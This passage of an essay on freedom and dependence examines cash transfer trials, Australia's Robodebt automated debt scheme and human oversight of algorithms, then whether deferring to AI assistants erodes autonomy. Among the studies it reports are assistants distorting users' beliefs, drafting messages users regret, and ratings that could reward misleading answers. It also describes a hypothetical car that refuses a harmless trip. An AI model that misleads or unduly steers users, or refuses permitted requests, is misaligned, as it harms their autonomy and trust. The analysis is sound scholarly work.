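*Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) reports other changes in the recipients' lives: better mental health and sleep, more savings, more giving to others and more time with friends. Recipients also felt more autonomous, and CTV News reports that this was especially true of women. Miriam Witz, one of the organisers, told the campaign group UBIE that the effects were strongest for people who are more dependent on others. That would make sense if the money worked partly by reducing dependence, but her claim is an organiser's summary of a small trial.

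The trials may have affected hours differently because different people took part. The German recipients lived alone, while the American trial included parents who could use the money to look after their children. The German trial also had so few recipients that it could have missed a modest change. In both countries, people knew the payments would end after three years, so giving up a career would have been risky, and neither trial shows what people would do with an income for life.

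The trials changed recipients' circumstances as well as how autonomous they felt. Recipients could spend the money on anything, and it came on top of their earnings, so they would still have had some income if they lost their jobs. This may explain why the results look so different from the reviewers' warning about dependence. The extra income made recipients less dependent on an employer, whereas someone who lives entirely on one payment depends on whoever pays it.

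### Depending on one provider

Marriage provides some of the best evidence about that kind of dependence. In a 2011 study that Chan and colleagues cite, Liana Sayer and others examined how American women's employment affected divorce. Having a job made women more likely to leave a marriage only if they were unhappy in it. The simplest explanation is that some women without jobs wanted to leave but could not afford to.

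This finding is about freedom because it concerns what people can do when they are dissatisfied. A husband who controls the money can have the kind of power over his wife that Pettit calls domination. She is less subject to it if she could afford to leave, even if she is happy and doesn't want to.

People can also lose the ability to leave over time. Women who divorce after 50 see their standard of living fall by 45% on average, compared with 21% for men. The gap affects even women who have jobs when they divorce, because years spent bringing up children have shortened their careers and lowered their earnings. Someone who lost her job to a machine could face the same problem. She might be able to return to work in the first year but not in the twentieth, even if her provider had never treated her badly.

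In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90%. These citizens were not strictly without paid work, but their jobs were also part of the welfare system. Across Arab countries, public employees report being happier than private-sector employees, and researchers attribute this to job security, higher pay and lighter workloads. Public jobs were attractive enough that many young people in the Gulf chose to stay unemployed until one came up rather than take a private job.

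The arrangement became less secure after oil prices fell in 2014. Governments tried to move citizens into private-sector jobs, but many expected higher wages than private firms would pay, and some lacked the skills. Governments also cut subsidies on necessities. When people objected, the authorities often restricted civic life and increased repression.

These citizens had depended on the state's decisions even when money was plentiful, and their good jobs gave them no power to challenge those decisions. Leaving the state was also harder than leaving a marriage, since someone who wants a different state usually has to find another country that will admit her and move there.

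German pensioners depend on the state for much of their income too. But the law sets out who qualifies and how much they receive, and an official cannot lawfully stop a pensioner's payments because he dislikes her opinions. Parliament can still change the rules, so her protection also depends on having a vote and on politicians needing it. Studies of people without jobs in today's economies cannot show whether politicians would need her as much in a whole society where machines did the work and supplied the revenue.

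## Robodebt, an automated decision people could not effectively contest

Like German pensioners, Australians on benefits had legal protection, including a right to have decisions about their payments reviewed. Yet from July 2015 to November 2019, their government used an automated system known as Robodebt to demand money from hundreds of thousands of them without a legal basis.

### How a year's wages became a debt

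Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, so recipients have to report their earnings every two weeks to Centrelink, the government's benefits service. Robodebt compared these reports with tax records. The federal judge Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, explained how it worked:

1. The system took a person's income from the tax records and spread it evenly over the fortnights under review.
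2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the average suggested an overpayment, the system sent a letter telling the person to confirm or update the income information by a certain date.
4. If she did not reply, or could not explain the difference, the system treated the average as her real income, recalculated her benefits and sent her a letter stating a debt.
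5. If she did not pay, the government could take the money from her tax refund or bank account, sue her, or add a penalty.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, or A$2,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the tax year, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her tax record shows only that she earned A$26,000 that year. The system divides this by 26 and assigns her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the ones when she was out of work.

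The size of her debt depends on the income test. The real tests were more complicated, but suppose the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. With no income, she is entitled to the full A$500. An imaginary income of A$1,000 would reduce that by A$450, to A$50. Over 13 fortnights, the system calculates an overpayment of A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

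The same calculation would be correct for someone who actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight. But according to ANU Reporter, Peter Whiteford, a professor who had warned about averaging in 2017, later analysed government data and found that almost no recipients with earnings had a fully stable income.

Under Robodebt, the woman had to show that she did not owe the money, although normally a creditor has to show that a debt exists. She would need payslips, bank statements or a letter from her old employer, and Murphy notes that people often struggled to find these records because they had to cover periods several years earlier.

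### What the courts and inquiries found

The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. At the peak in 2017, it issued 20,000 debt notices a week, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

Some people who challenged their debts won. By the end of May 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed officials' decisions, had rejected averaging in about 29 cases. The government kept using averaging and did not appeal to a court, which could have settled the question for everyone. In November 2019, in a test case called *Amato*, it agreed that a debt based on averaging was invalid. It later cancelled such debts, promised refunds and paid A$112 million to settle a class action. When Murphy approved that settlement in 2021, he wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known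 averaging was unreliable, but that there was little evidence they had known it was unlawful.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, uncovered thousands of documents that changed this picture. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) quotes the Commission's account of how the scheme began. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services warned that averaging might not comply with the law. In February 2015, the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, signed a briefing reporting the department's advice that the scheme would need new legislation. But the proposal sent to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change. The Commission found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the earlier advice had disappeared. It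 also found that the scheme's cruelty and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, almost three years before the scheme ended.

The documents allowed the claimants to make the more serious allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. In 2025 the government agreed to pay up to A$548.5 million more, and Beach approved the agreement in June 2026. Up to A$475 million of this is compensation. People who lost money to an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without providing evidence, or document their losses and ask for more. People who received an unlawful demand but paid nothing can get A$1,000 if they show the demand harmed them. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after someone close to them died, if a Robodebt contributed to the death.

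Nobody receives compensation automatically. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) gave 6 March 2026 as the deadline for registering, although Beach later accepted forms that arrived by mid-May. About 116,000 people registered according to Beach, or about 125,000 according to SBS. The 2021 settlement covered about 648,000 people, though not all of them would qualify for the new payments. One objector complained that victims would again have to prove something about a time when they had been too poor to get medical help or keep records.

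In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC, 2026) published its findings on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled another department while officials were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and in 2017 Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The NACC did not refer either official to prosecutors, because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove a crime. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* reports that the NACC cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corruption.

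The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years. According to the Australian Greens, the Royal Commission instead put the scheme's net cost at A$565 million, and that was before the second settlement. The New Daily (2026) reports a total cost of more than A$2.4 billion. This is close to the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, so most of it may be money the government was never owed.

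### What people lost besides money

Group members who objected to the 2021 settlement told the court about hardship, anxiety and shame at being wrongly labelled welfare cheats. Some said they had thought about suicide, and one mother said her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for money he did not owe. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Albanese quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal, and it made many people feel like criminals".

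Many of these people clearly lost negative freedom. Felicity de Somerville, a mother from Melbourne, told reporters that Centrelink took A$11,500 from her bank account without warning in 2017, according to Michael West Media's *‘Grossly disappointing’* (2026). Berlin's account applies easily because the people who designed and ran the system are responsible for what it took. Victims also lost real freedom, and a refund restores only part of it, because someone who could not pay her rent in 2017 cannot use money she receives in 2020 to pay it on time.

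About 52,000 people received unlawful demands but never paid anything, though the threat of a penalty or a court case still interfered with them. The republican account also applies to people who never received a letter, because anyone who had claimed benefits and worked irregularly was exposed to a demand they could do little to resist.

The letters stating a debt told people they could ask for a review but did not explain the basis of the debt, so people could not tell whether it was wrong (UTS, 2023). This weakens any reply from the government that its power was not arbitrary because people could ask for a review. The woman in the example would have seen the mistake at once if her letter had said that Centrelink had divided her annual wages by 26. Instead, she would have had to work this out herself or find a lawyer, and Murphy stresses that recipients had much less money and information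 than the government.

Winning at the tribunal changed only the decision about a person's own debt. The government went on averaging other people's incomes, including those of people too ill, frightened or busy to appeal. When the same rule produces hundreds of thousands of decisions, people need to be able to contest the rule as well as each result. The Royal Commission addressed this by recommending that the benefits agency alert senior officials to tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues, and that important first-instance rulings be published so that other recipients could use them.

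Complaining in public was also risky. Beach quotes the Commission's finding that Alan Tudge, then minister for human services, abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism of the scheme. A person who depends on a department for her food has good reason to fear a minister who might discuss her file with a newspaper, so she is not free by Pettit's eyeball test.

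### The machine, the officials and the missing checks

Robodebt's central calculation was a simple division followed by a subtraction, so a machine does not have to be intelligent to be part of a system that dominates people. It does not have to be an agent either, since here the state was the agent that dominated people and the software was its instrument.

Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher at RMIT University, says in the university's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down* that people failed to judge the machine's limits, as if they had given a job to an underqualified employee, and that the machine itself did not fail. The comparison is only partly right, because a better-qualified machine could not have done the job either. An annual total does not show what someone earned in March. A more capable system might have warned officials about this, but the department's own lawyers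 had already told them that averaging was a problem.

The officials and ministers bear most of the blame because they chose the rule, left it out of the Cabinet proposal and kept using it after the tribunal had repeatedly rejected it. If they had used the same software to flag differences for investigation instead of treating them as debts, it would have done far less harm.

Automation still made things worse. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the Royal Commission called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. A clerk who phoned the woman's former employer would have learned that she left in December. Clerks also work slowly, and they can object. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Commission described the system as extremely rigid, since it would keep applying its rules until a person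 changed them. But a clerk would have protected the woman only if allowed to investigate, and a clerk ordered to accept the average would have sent the same letter.

Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* distinguishes several ways governments use computers, from helping to establish facts to making the final decision. Robodebt used them for both. Officials set the aim of recovering overpayments, but they delegated decisions as well as tasks, letting the system determine what each person had earned and whether she was in debt.

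### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people some protection against such decisions. They have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them to a similar degree. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human intervene, give her view and contest the result. A law that authorises automation must include its own suitable safeguards.

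The EU Court of Justice has made it harder to avoid the rule by claiming that a decision was not "solely" automated. In the SCHUFA case, which it decided in December 2023, a German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could not get an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA denied making a decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

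In February 2025, the court ruled on the right to an explanation in a case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because she failed an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data about her would have changed the outcome might be. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

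Under these rights, Centrelink would have had to tell the woman in the example that the result depended on when she earned her wages, and she could have insisted that a person look at her case. But Article 22 allows governments to automate decisions by passing a law, and the Australian parliament, with a similar power, might have passed a law authorising averaging. Her protection would then have depended on the safeguards in that law.

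Australia's Royal Commission recommended a legal framework for automation in government, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations and public access to the rules and algorithms. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions and a ban on collecting disputed debts unless the law expressly allows it. The government accepted the recommendations fully or in principle, but iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that it promised only to consider the framework and the audit body. The Australian legal scholar Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms made or planned since then protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes.

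### Whether human reviewers correct mistakes

A right to human review helps only if the reviewer might disagree with the machine. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and government, examined 41 policies that require such oversight. Green concluded from research on how people use these algorithms that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also warned that a nominal reviewer can make a faulty system look acceptable and take the blame when it fails.

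An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, published in 2025, supports his concern. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow advice from a system that discriminated as from one designed to be fair, so having a human make the final choice did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

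People do sometimes catch a machine's mistakes. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied an American child welfare hotline in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff used a computer-generated risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, but a technical fault had produced wrong scores for some families. They were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

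The hotline staff could check the score against other information they had about the families. Participants in the European experiment would have had to notice a bias that may not be visible in any single application. A Robodebt reviewer would almost certainly have spotted the error from the woman's payslips, but could not have spotted it from an average of A$1,000 a fortnight alone.

The tribunal members who rejected averaging were also human reviewers. They were independent of the department and could ask whether its method was lawful, as well as whether it had followed that method correctly. The department kept using averaging despite their rulings. Better reviewers would not have solved that problem, because someone also had to make the department apply the rulings to everyone else.

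### Republican freedom and present-day algorithms

The political theorist Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, applies the republican account to the algorithms that choose advertisements and social media posts. He argues that they already dominate their users, because they and the companies behind them can influence what people do and think without having to answer for it. Users lack "antipower", Pettit's term for the ability to control in return those who have power over them.

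One of Hamilton's examples is a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window so that ring advertisements don't appear on other devices and spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he changes his behaviour to avoid what the algorithm might do, as a slave might flatter a master. In a more serious example, researchers made Facebook users' feeds more positive or negative, and the users' own posts changed in the same direction. Hamilton accepts that recent studies have weakened some fears about social media, including the fear that it radicalises people, but his argument depends only on the companies' power to influence users.

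Hamilton also describes the domination of whole political communities. Facebook's managers decided whether to remove posts in which Myanmar's military incited hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and the victims had no say. When a man tried to run a chatbot for mayor, OpenAI ended the attempt by cutting off his access to its software. Hamilton does not think OpenAI's decision was necessarily wrong, but a private company had removed a possible candidate from an election.

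The ring example is weaker than the political ones. Hamilton follows Pettit, who holds that interference is unjust only if it is a more or less intentional attempt to make someone's choices worse, and an advertiser trying to sell rings is not trying to ruin a proposal. Critics could also say that newspapers and television have the same kind of influence. Hamilton agrees, and says a republican could object to them too. But that answer is open to the mugger objection, because it makes domination very common. Centrelink's power to empty a bank account is easier to recognise as domination than a company's power to choose which video comes next.

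Hamilton also answers Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who argued in "Rule by Automation" (2022) that algorithms could reduce domination in government. They wrote that an algorithm has no will and leaves less to an official's discretion, mood or prejudice, but that the people's representatives should control it and citizens should be able to contest its decisions. Hamilton accepts that algorithms could reduce domination as long as both conditions hold.

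Robodebt, which Hamilton does not discuss, shows how weakly a government can meet those conditions. Elected ministers were in charge of the system, citizens had a formal right of appeal, and the software treated everyone with the same records alike, unaffected by fatigue or mood. But ministers and senior officials had used their discretion when they chose the rule, and a person appealing against one debt could hardly challenge that choice.

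Social media users can leave by deleting their accounts, an option benefit recipients lack. Hamilton replies that avoiding data collection altogether would mean almost giving up the internet, including for work, and that people who leave still live under politicians whom other users elected. He wants companies to explain their recommendations and make them easier to override, and international institutions that can hold multinational companies to account. Hamilton counts the "Not Interested" button that some platforms already have as a small amount of antipower, but the company still decides what the button does and can remove it.

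## Handing personal decisions to AI assistants

People choose to ask AI assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, what to text a boyfriend or whether to take a job, whereas nobody asked Centrelink to average their income. They can also ignore the assistant's answer, so they keep their negative freedom. They may lose positive freedom if they stop running their lives by their own judgement, and this loss is hard to notice because they asked for the help and are usually pleased with it.

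### Disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude, the assistant of the AI company Anthropic, during one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are false, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An assistant could disempower her in three ways:

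1. It leads her to believe that the site is degraded scrubland, when in fact endangered species live there.
2. She knows the facts and cares about the forest, but the conversation presses her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above it.
3. She knows the facts and wants to protect the forest, but she is short of time and asks the assistant to write her public comment, which does not express her position.

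The opposite errors could lead her to defend scrubland in the belief that it is precious forest. Sharma and colleagues are concerned with whether her decision reflects the facts and her own values, not with what happens to the trees.

Their definition of disempowerment depends on what happens to a person, not on which abilities she keeps. The woman with the badly drafted comment is disempowered even though she could have written a good one herself. A sailor who forgets how to navigate by the stars because he has satellite navigation has lost a skill, but he is not disempowered under this definition.

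A transcript seldom reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated each remaining conversation's potential for the three kinds of disempowerment, each as none, mild, moderate or severe. For actions, "moderate" meant regularly handing over significant but isolated decisions, and "severe" meant handing over many decisions in different areas of life. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" as agreeing with "severe".

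Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). The other two kinds were rarer, but each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of the most common kind.

Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health or on society and culture, but less than 1% of those on software development. Some users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before replying, then came back for the next message. Others asked who was right in a quarrel, and the assistant told them their partner was "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users mostly sought these scripts and judgments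 themselves and seldom disputed them.

Some conversations showed signs that this potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators as a result. In 0.018%, users had acted in ways that did not fit their values. Many of them regretted sending a message the assistant had drafted, and made remarks such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the assistant.

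To study change over time, Sharma and colleagues used a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. The cause is unknown. Personal topics became more common, but the rates also rose within those topics. New Claude models came out around the time of the sharpest rise, but the increase was gradual. People may also have grown more willing to confide in an assistant, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

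Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Ratings were also above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average where they had acted against their own values, probably because many of those users had noticed and regretted it. Training an assistant to maximise such ratings could therefore encourage it to mislead people in ways they do not notice. The researchers tested one of the models that Anthropic uses to score answers during training and found that it neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised disempowering answers.

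All of this concerns one company's product, and other assistants have different users and reply differently. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic, and they used Anthropic's models to do the rating, though it is somewhat reassuring that they published unflattering results. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not tell whether someone who asked "what should I do?" ten times in an evening then did something other than what the assistant advised.

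### Whether chosen deference is autonomous

Sharma and colleagues accept that people can defer without being disempowered, as adults do when they willingly enter relationships in which someone else has authority. But they say little about when people can defer and still run their own lives. The American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin developed ideas that help answer that question.

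In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting a cigarette, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want cigarettes. He held that a person's will is free when she can act on the desires she wants to act on. An addict who hates his addiction lacks this freedom. Frankfurt also described a willing addict, who is glad of his craving but would go on taking the drug even if he changed his mind. Frankfurt thought this addict takes the drug of his own free will even though his will is not free.

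Someone who consults an assistant about everything could be like either Frankfurt's willing addict or his unwilling one. Sharma and colleagues describe some highly dependent users who kept coming back after saying they meant to act on their own, and these users resemble the unwilling addict. If a user is happy with the habit, her autonomy on Frankfurt's account also depends on whether she could stop if she came to want to.

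Frankfurt's account leaves a gap because second-order desires have causes too. If an assistant flattered a woman until she was glad to rely on it, her approval would not show that she relied on it freely. In *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), Dworkin tried to close this gap by defining autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's deeper values. He added that manipulation or deception must not have subverted that reflection.

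Dworkin thought people could be autonomous without deciding everything for themselves. His example was Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas for release. Ulysses gave up control for an hour because of what he wanted for his life. Dworkin concluded that autonomy must be judged by how someone leads her life over time, rather than one choice at a time. By this standard, a nun who takes a vow of obedience after long thought may be autonomous. Raz's standard would be harder to meet, since he valued the capacity for autonomy for the sake of exercising it.

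A freely chosen habit of deferring to a machine can therefore be autonomous, but only if the person could still notice that the habit was going wrong and give it up. A driver who follows a route planner easily meets this condition. She picks the destination and the planner finds the route. Its settings involve small value judgements, such as preferring speed to scenery, but she can change them, and she will notice if a route is plainly wrong.

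The driver has chosen a destination and delegates only the task of getting there, but a woman who asks an assistant whether to leave her partner is delegating a decision. Raz thought decisions of this kind give a life its shape. The answer depends on how much she values loyalty, excitement or peace, and on what she can forgive. If she does not say, the assistant has to guess at these things to give a definite answer. She also has no good way to discover a mistake, because she will never see the life she would have had otherwise. The assistant has only her side of the story, and Sharma and colleagues found that the beliefs most often at risk of distortion were about what other people think and feel.

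However, people have always taken such questions to friends, parents and priests, and few would say that this takes away their autonomy. Much depends on what they ask for. The woman could ask the assistant to list what she seems to care about, or to put her partner's case as fairly as it can, and then make up her own mind. Sharma and colleagues would rate that conversation as having no potential to distort her values. It also matters that a friend, unlike an assistant, may know the partner, will still be around after the break-up, and does not give the same kind of advice to millions of other people.

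The republican account raises a further problem that neither Frankfurt nor Dworkin addresses. The company that runs the assistant can change how it answers without consulting her, and she may not be able to tell. If she has stopped forming her own view, she has nothing to compare the new advice with.

### "When Autonomy Breaks"

Some writers think that the habit of deferring will spread until people can no longer give it up. The legal scholar Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that this would happen even if AI served people's interests perfectly. His argument rests on four assumptions:

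1. People have autonomy, and no reward could adequately compensate them for losing it.
2. AI will become smarter than people at a wide range of tasks.
3. People will hand over more and more decisions, until it becomes illogical to decide for oneself and get worse results.
4. Institutions will come to prefer machines' decisions and will resist human ones.

People who handed their personal decisions to AI assistants would lose the skills they stopped using, including critical thinking, and find it hard to go back. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which an American court puts a guardian in charge of someone's affairs. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for thirteen years, while her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule. Krook also imagines a very safe car that refuses to drive someone to a best friend's birthday party because the weather is bad.

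The first and third assumptions conflict. If nothing can make up for the loss of autonomy, keeping it is never illogical, however poor one's decisions are. Krook could reply that people give up autonomy gradually, letting software choose a song, then a dinner, then a date, and losing very little each time. That is plausible, but it changes the argument. People's mistake would then be overlooking a loss that builds up slowly, and someone who noticed it could sensibly stop.

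The first assumption is also too strong. A patient under anaesthetic gives up all control for two hours, and a successful operation compensates her well. Krook defends the assumption with the example of the "happy slave", answering slave owners in the American South who claimed that their slaves were happy. He says that people in captivity cannot be truly happy. His case would be safer if he said that slavery wrongs people whether or not they are happy, because it would then not depend on a psychological claim that might be false of contented users of AI.

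Krook's comparisons to slaves and Spears fit his fourth assumption, under which refusing is no longer possible, much better than his third. Slaves and Spears did not choose their position and could not simply leave it, whereas a man who asks an assistant what to cook can stop asking. The car that will not start also fits the fourth assumption.

Krook supports the second assumption by citing research in which the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubled about every seven months. Those were mostly software tasks with checkable answers. No comparable test exists for whether to leave a partner, so even a very capable system might not be recognisably "smarter" about that decision.

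The third assumption is a prediction about behaviour, and the evidence is mixed. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had already used AI what they would hand over to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf. Each judged nine of 45 scenarios, one from each of nine areas of life. They were most willing to delegate travel and communication, and less willing to delegate health, mental health and professional matters. Many said in their own words that they wanted the AI to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say. People who worried that automating an activity would make it less fulfilling wanted less automation.

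These statements are about imagined cases, though, and people who had already used AI for a task were more willing to delegate it. Communication may also be riskier to hand over than it seems, because it includes the personal messages that some users in Sharma's study regretted sending.

A randomised trial suggests that many people will follow AI advice without proof that it improves their lives, whereas Krook expected them to defer to AI because its judgement would be better than theirs. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Lennart Luettgau and colleagues had about 2,300 British adults talk to an AI model. Three quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with it for twenty minutes later said they had followed its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, they were no better off than a comparison group.

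### Whether people value deciding for its own sake

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) describes an experiment that tested whether people value making a decision for its own sake. If they cared only about results, they would give up a decision as soon as someone else could make it slightly better. People usually keep control in order to get what they want, so the experiment had to separate the value of deciding from the value of its results.

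They did this in two parts. In the first, one player, the principal, holds the right to choose between two projects. She prefers one, and a second player, the agent, prefers the other. Whoever chooses the project also sets an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds, and bears its cost. The principal can name a minimum effort, and the decision passes to the agent only if the agent's effort reaches that minimum.

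In one version of the game, the principal gets 180 points if her own project succeeds, 140 if the agent's succeeds, and 100 if the chosen project fails. Whoever decides also chooses an effort level and loses points equal to its square divided by 100. If the principal keeps the decision, her best choice is an effort of 40, which gives a 40% chance of success and subtracts 16 points, so she can expect 0.4 × 180 + 0.6 × 100 − 16 = 116. If the agent decides and chooses 40, she can expect 0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × 100, which is also 116. A principal who cares only about her average winnings should therefore hand over the decision to any agent who will put in at least 40. If she insists on at least 90, she is requiring an expected 136 points, about 17% more than she can expect from keeping the decision.

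Real players may also dislike risk, so the second part corrected for that. The principals saw lotteries with the same prizes and probabilities as their earlier choices, but with nothing to decide. For each lottery, they stated the smallest sure payment they would accept instead of playing it. On average, they valued the lottery that matched giving up the decision 16.7% more than the one that matched keeping it, so they had in effect demanded that premium for letting someone else decide.

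The result held up when Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment in Cologne with 60 people in the principal's role and found a premium of 17.0%. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, an entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication on record and counts it as a success. Buffat and colleagues also tested pairs who had to agree on every choice. The premium averaged 17.6% across these pairs, but it was 8.6% for the 21 pairs who worked together smoothly and 38.7% for the nine in which someone felt excluded or gave up. With so few pairs, this difference is only suggestive, but it may mean that people are more reluctant to give up a decision when they already feel they have too little say.

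This evidence weakens two of Krook's assumptions. People keep decisions even when handing them over would get slightly better results, so a machine would have to be noticeably better before they deferred to it for its results alone. But they valued control at about a sixth of the stakes, which is far from treating it as something they would never trade. A small game about points may be a poor guide to what people would accept in exchange for control of their whole lives.

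The experiment doesn't show that people dislike being in someone else's power, either. Later experiments in France and Japan also found that people valued the right to decide, but did not attribute this to a wish for power over others or independence from them. Pettit's argument does not depend on what people want, but he can't easily use these results to support it.

The agent in these games was also another person with opposing interests, and people may feel differently about a machine. In the earlier research that Wheeler and colleagues review, some people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it still outperforms humans, while others give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's. People tend to rely on algorithms less for tasks they regard as subjective.

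In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to forecast students' test scores and offered them an imperfect statistical model to help. People were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. Giving people a little control therefore seems to help designers who want them to accept good advice. But a company could also win people's trust with a control that makes little difference, like the "Not Interested" button in Hamilton's account of social media.

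People sometimes prefer not to make a decision themselves. Nils Köbis and colleagues, in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), paid people according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they could instead set a machine's general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit, more than 80% cheated to some extent. They did not have to tell the machine to lie, because the vague goal left that decision to it. Most of these people would not have made the same false report themselves, but it may still have been what they wanted from the machine.

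### Whether relying on AI weakens skill and judgement

A person who hands over decisions can take them back only if she is still able to make them. The best-known evidence that doctors may lose a skill to AI is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics who examine patients' bowels for growths that can turn into cancer. The clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before and after the software arrived.

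Before they started using the software, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients and unlikely to be due to chance.

The drop may not be due to lost skill, however. In the later period the doctors examined another 734 patients with the software, so the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the heavier workload could have made them less thorough. Even with the software they found growths in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before. This suggests something else had changed, perhaps the patients or the pace. It is reasonable to suspect that the doctors lost skill, but nobody had randomly assigned doctors to get used to the software, and three months is a short time for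 experts to lose a skill.

Randomised trials give clearer results about people who are still learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students different kinds of help with mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those with only their books and notes, but scored 17% lower in an exam taken without the chatbot. A third group used a version that gave hints instead of answers. They did even better on the practice problems, and no worse in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

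Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study of 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar set of tools. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and were not significantly faster. People who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code. Tamkin also works at Anthropic, which again had little to gain from the result.

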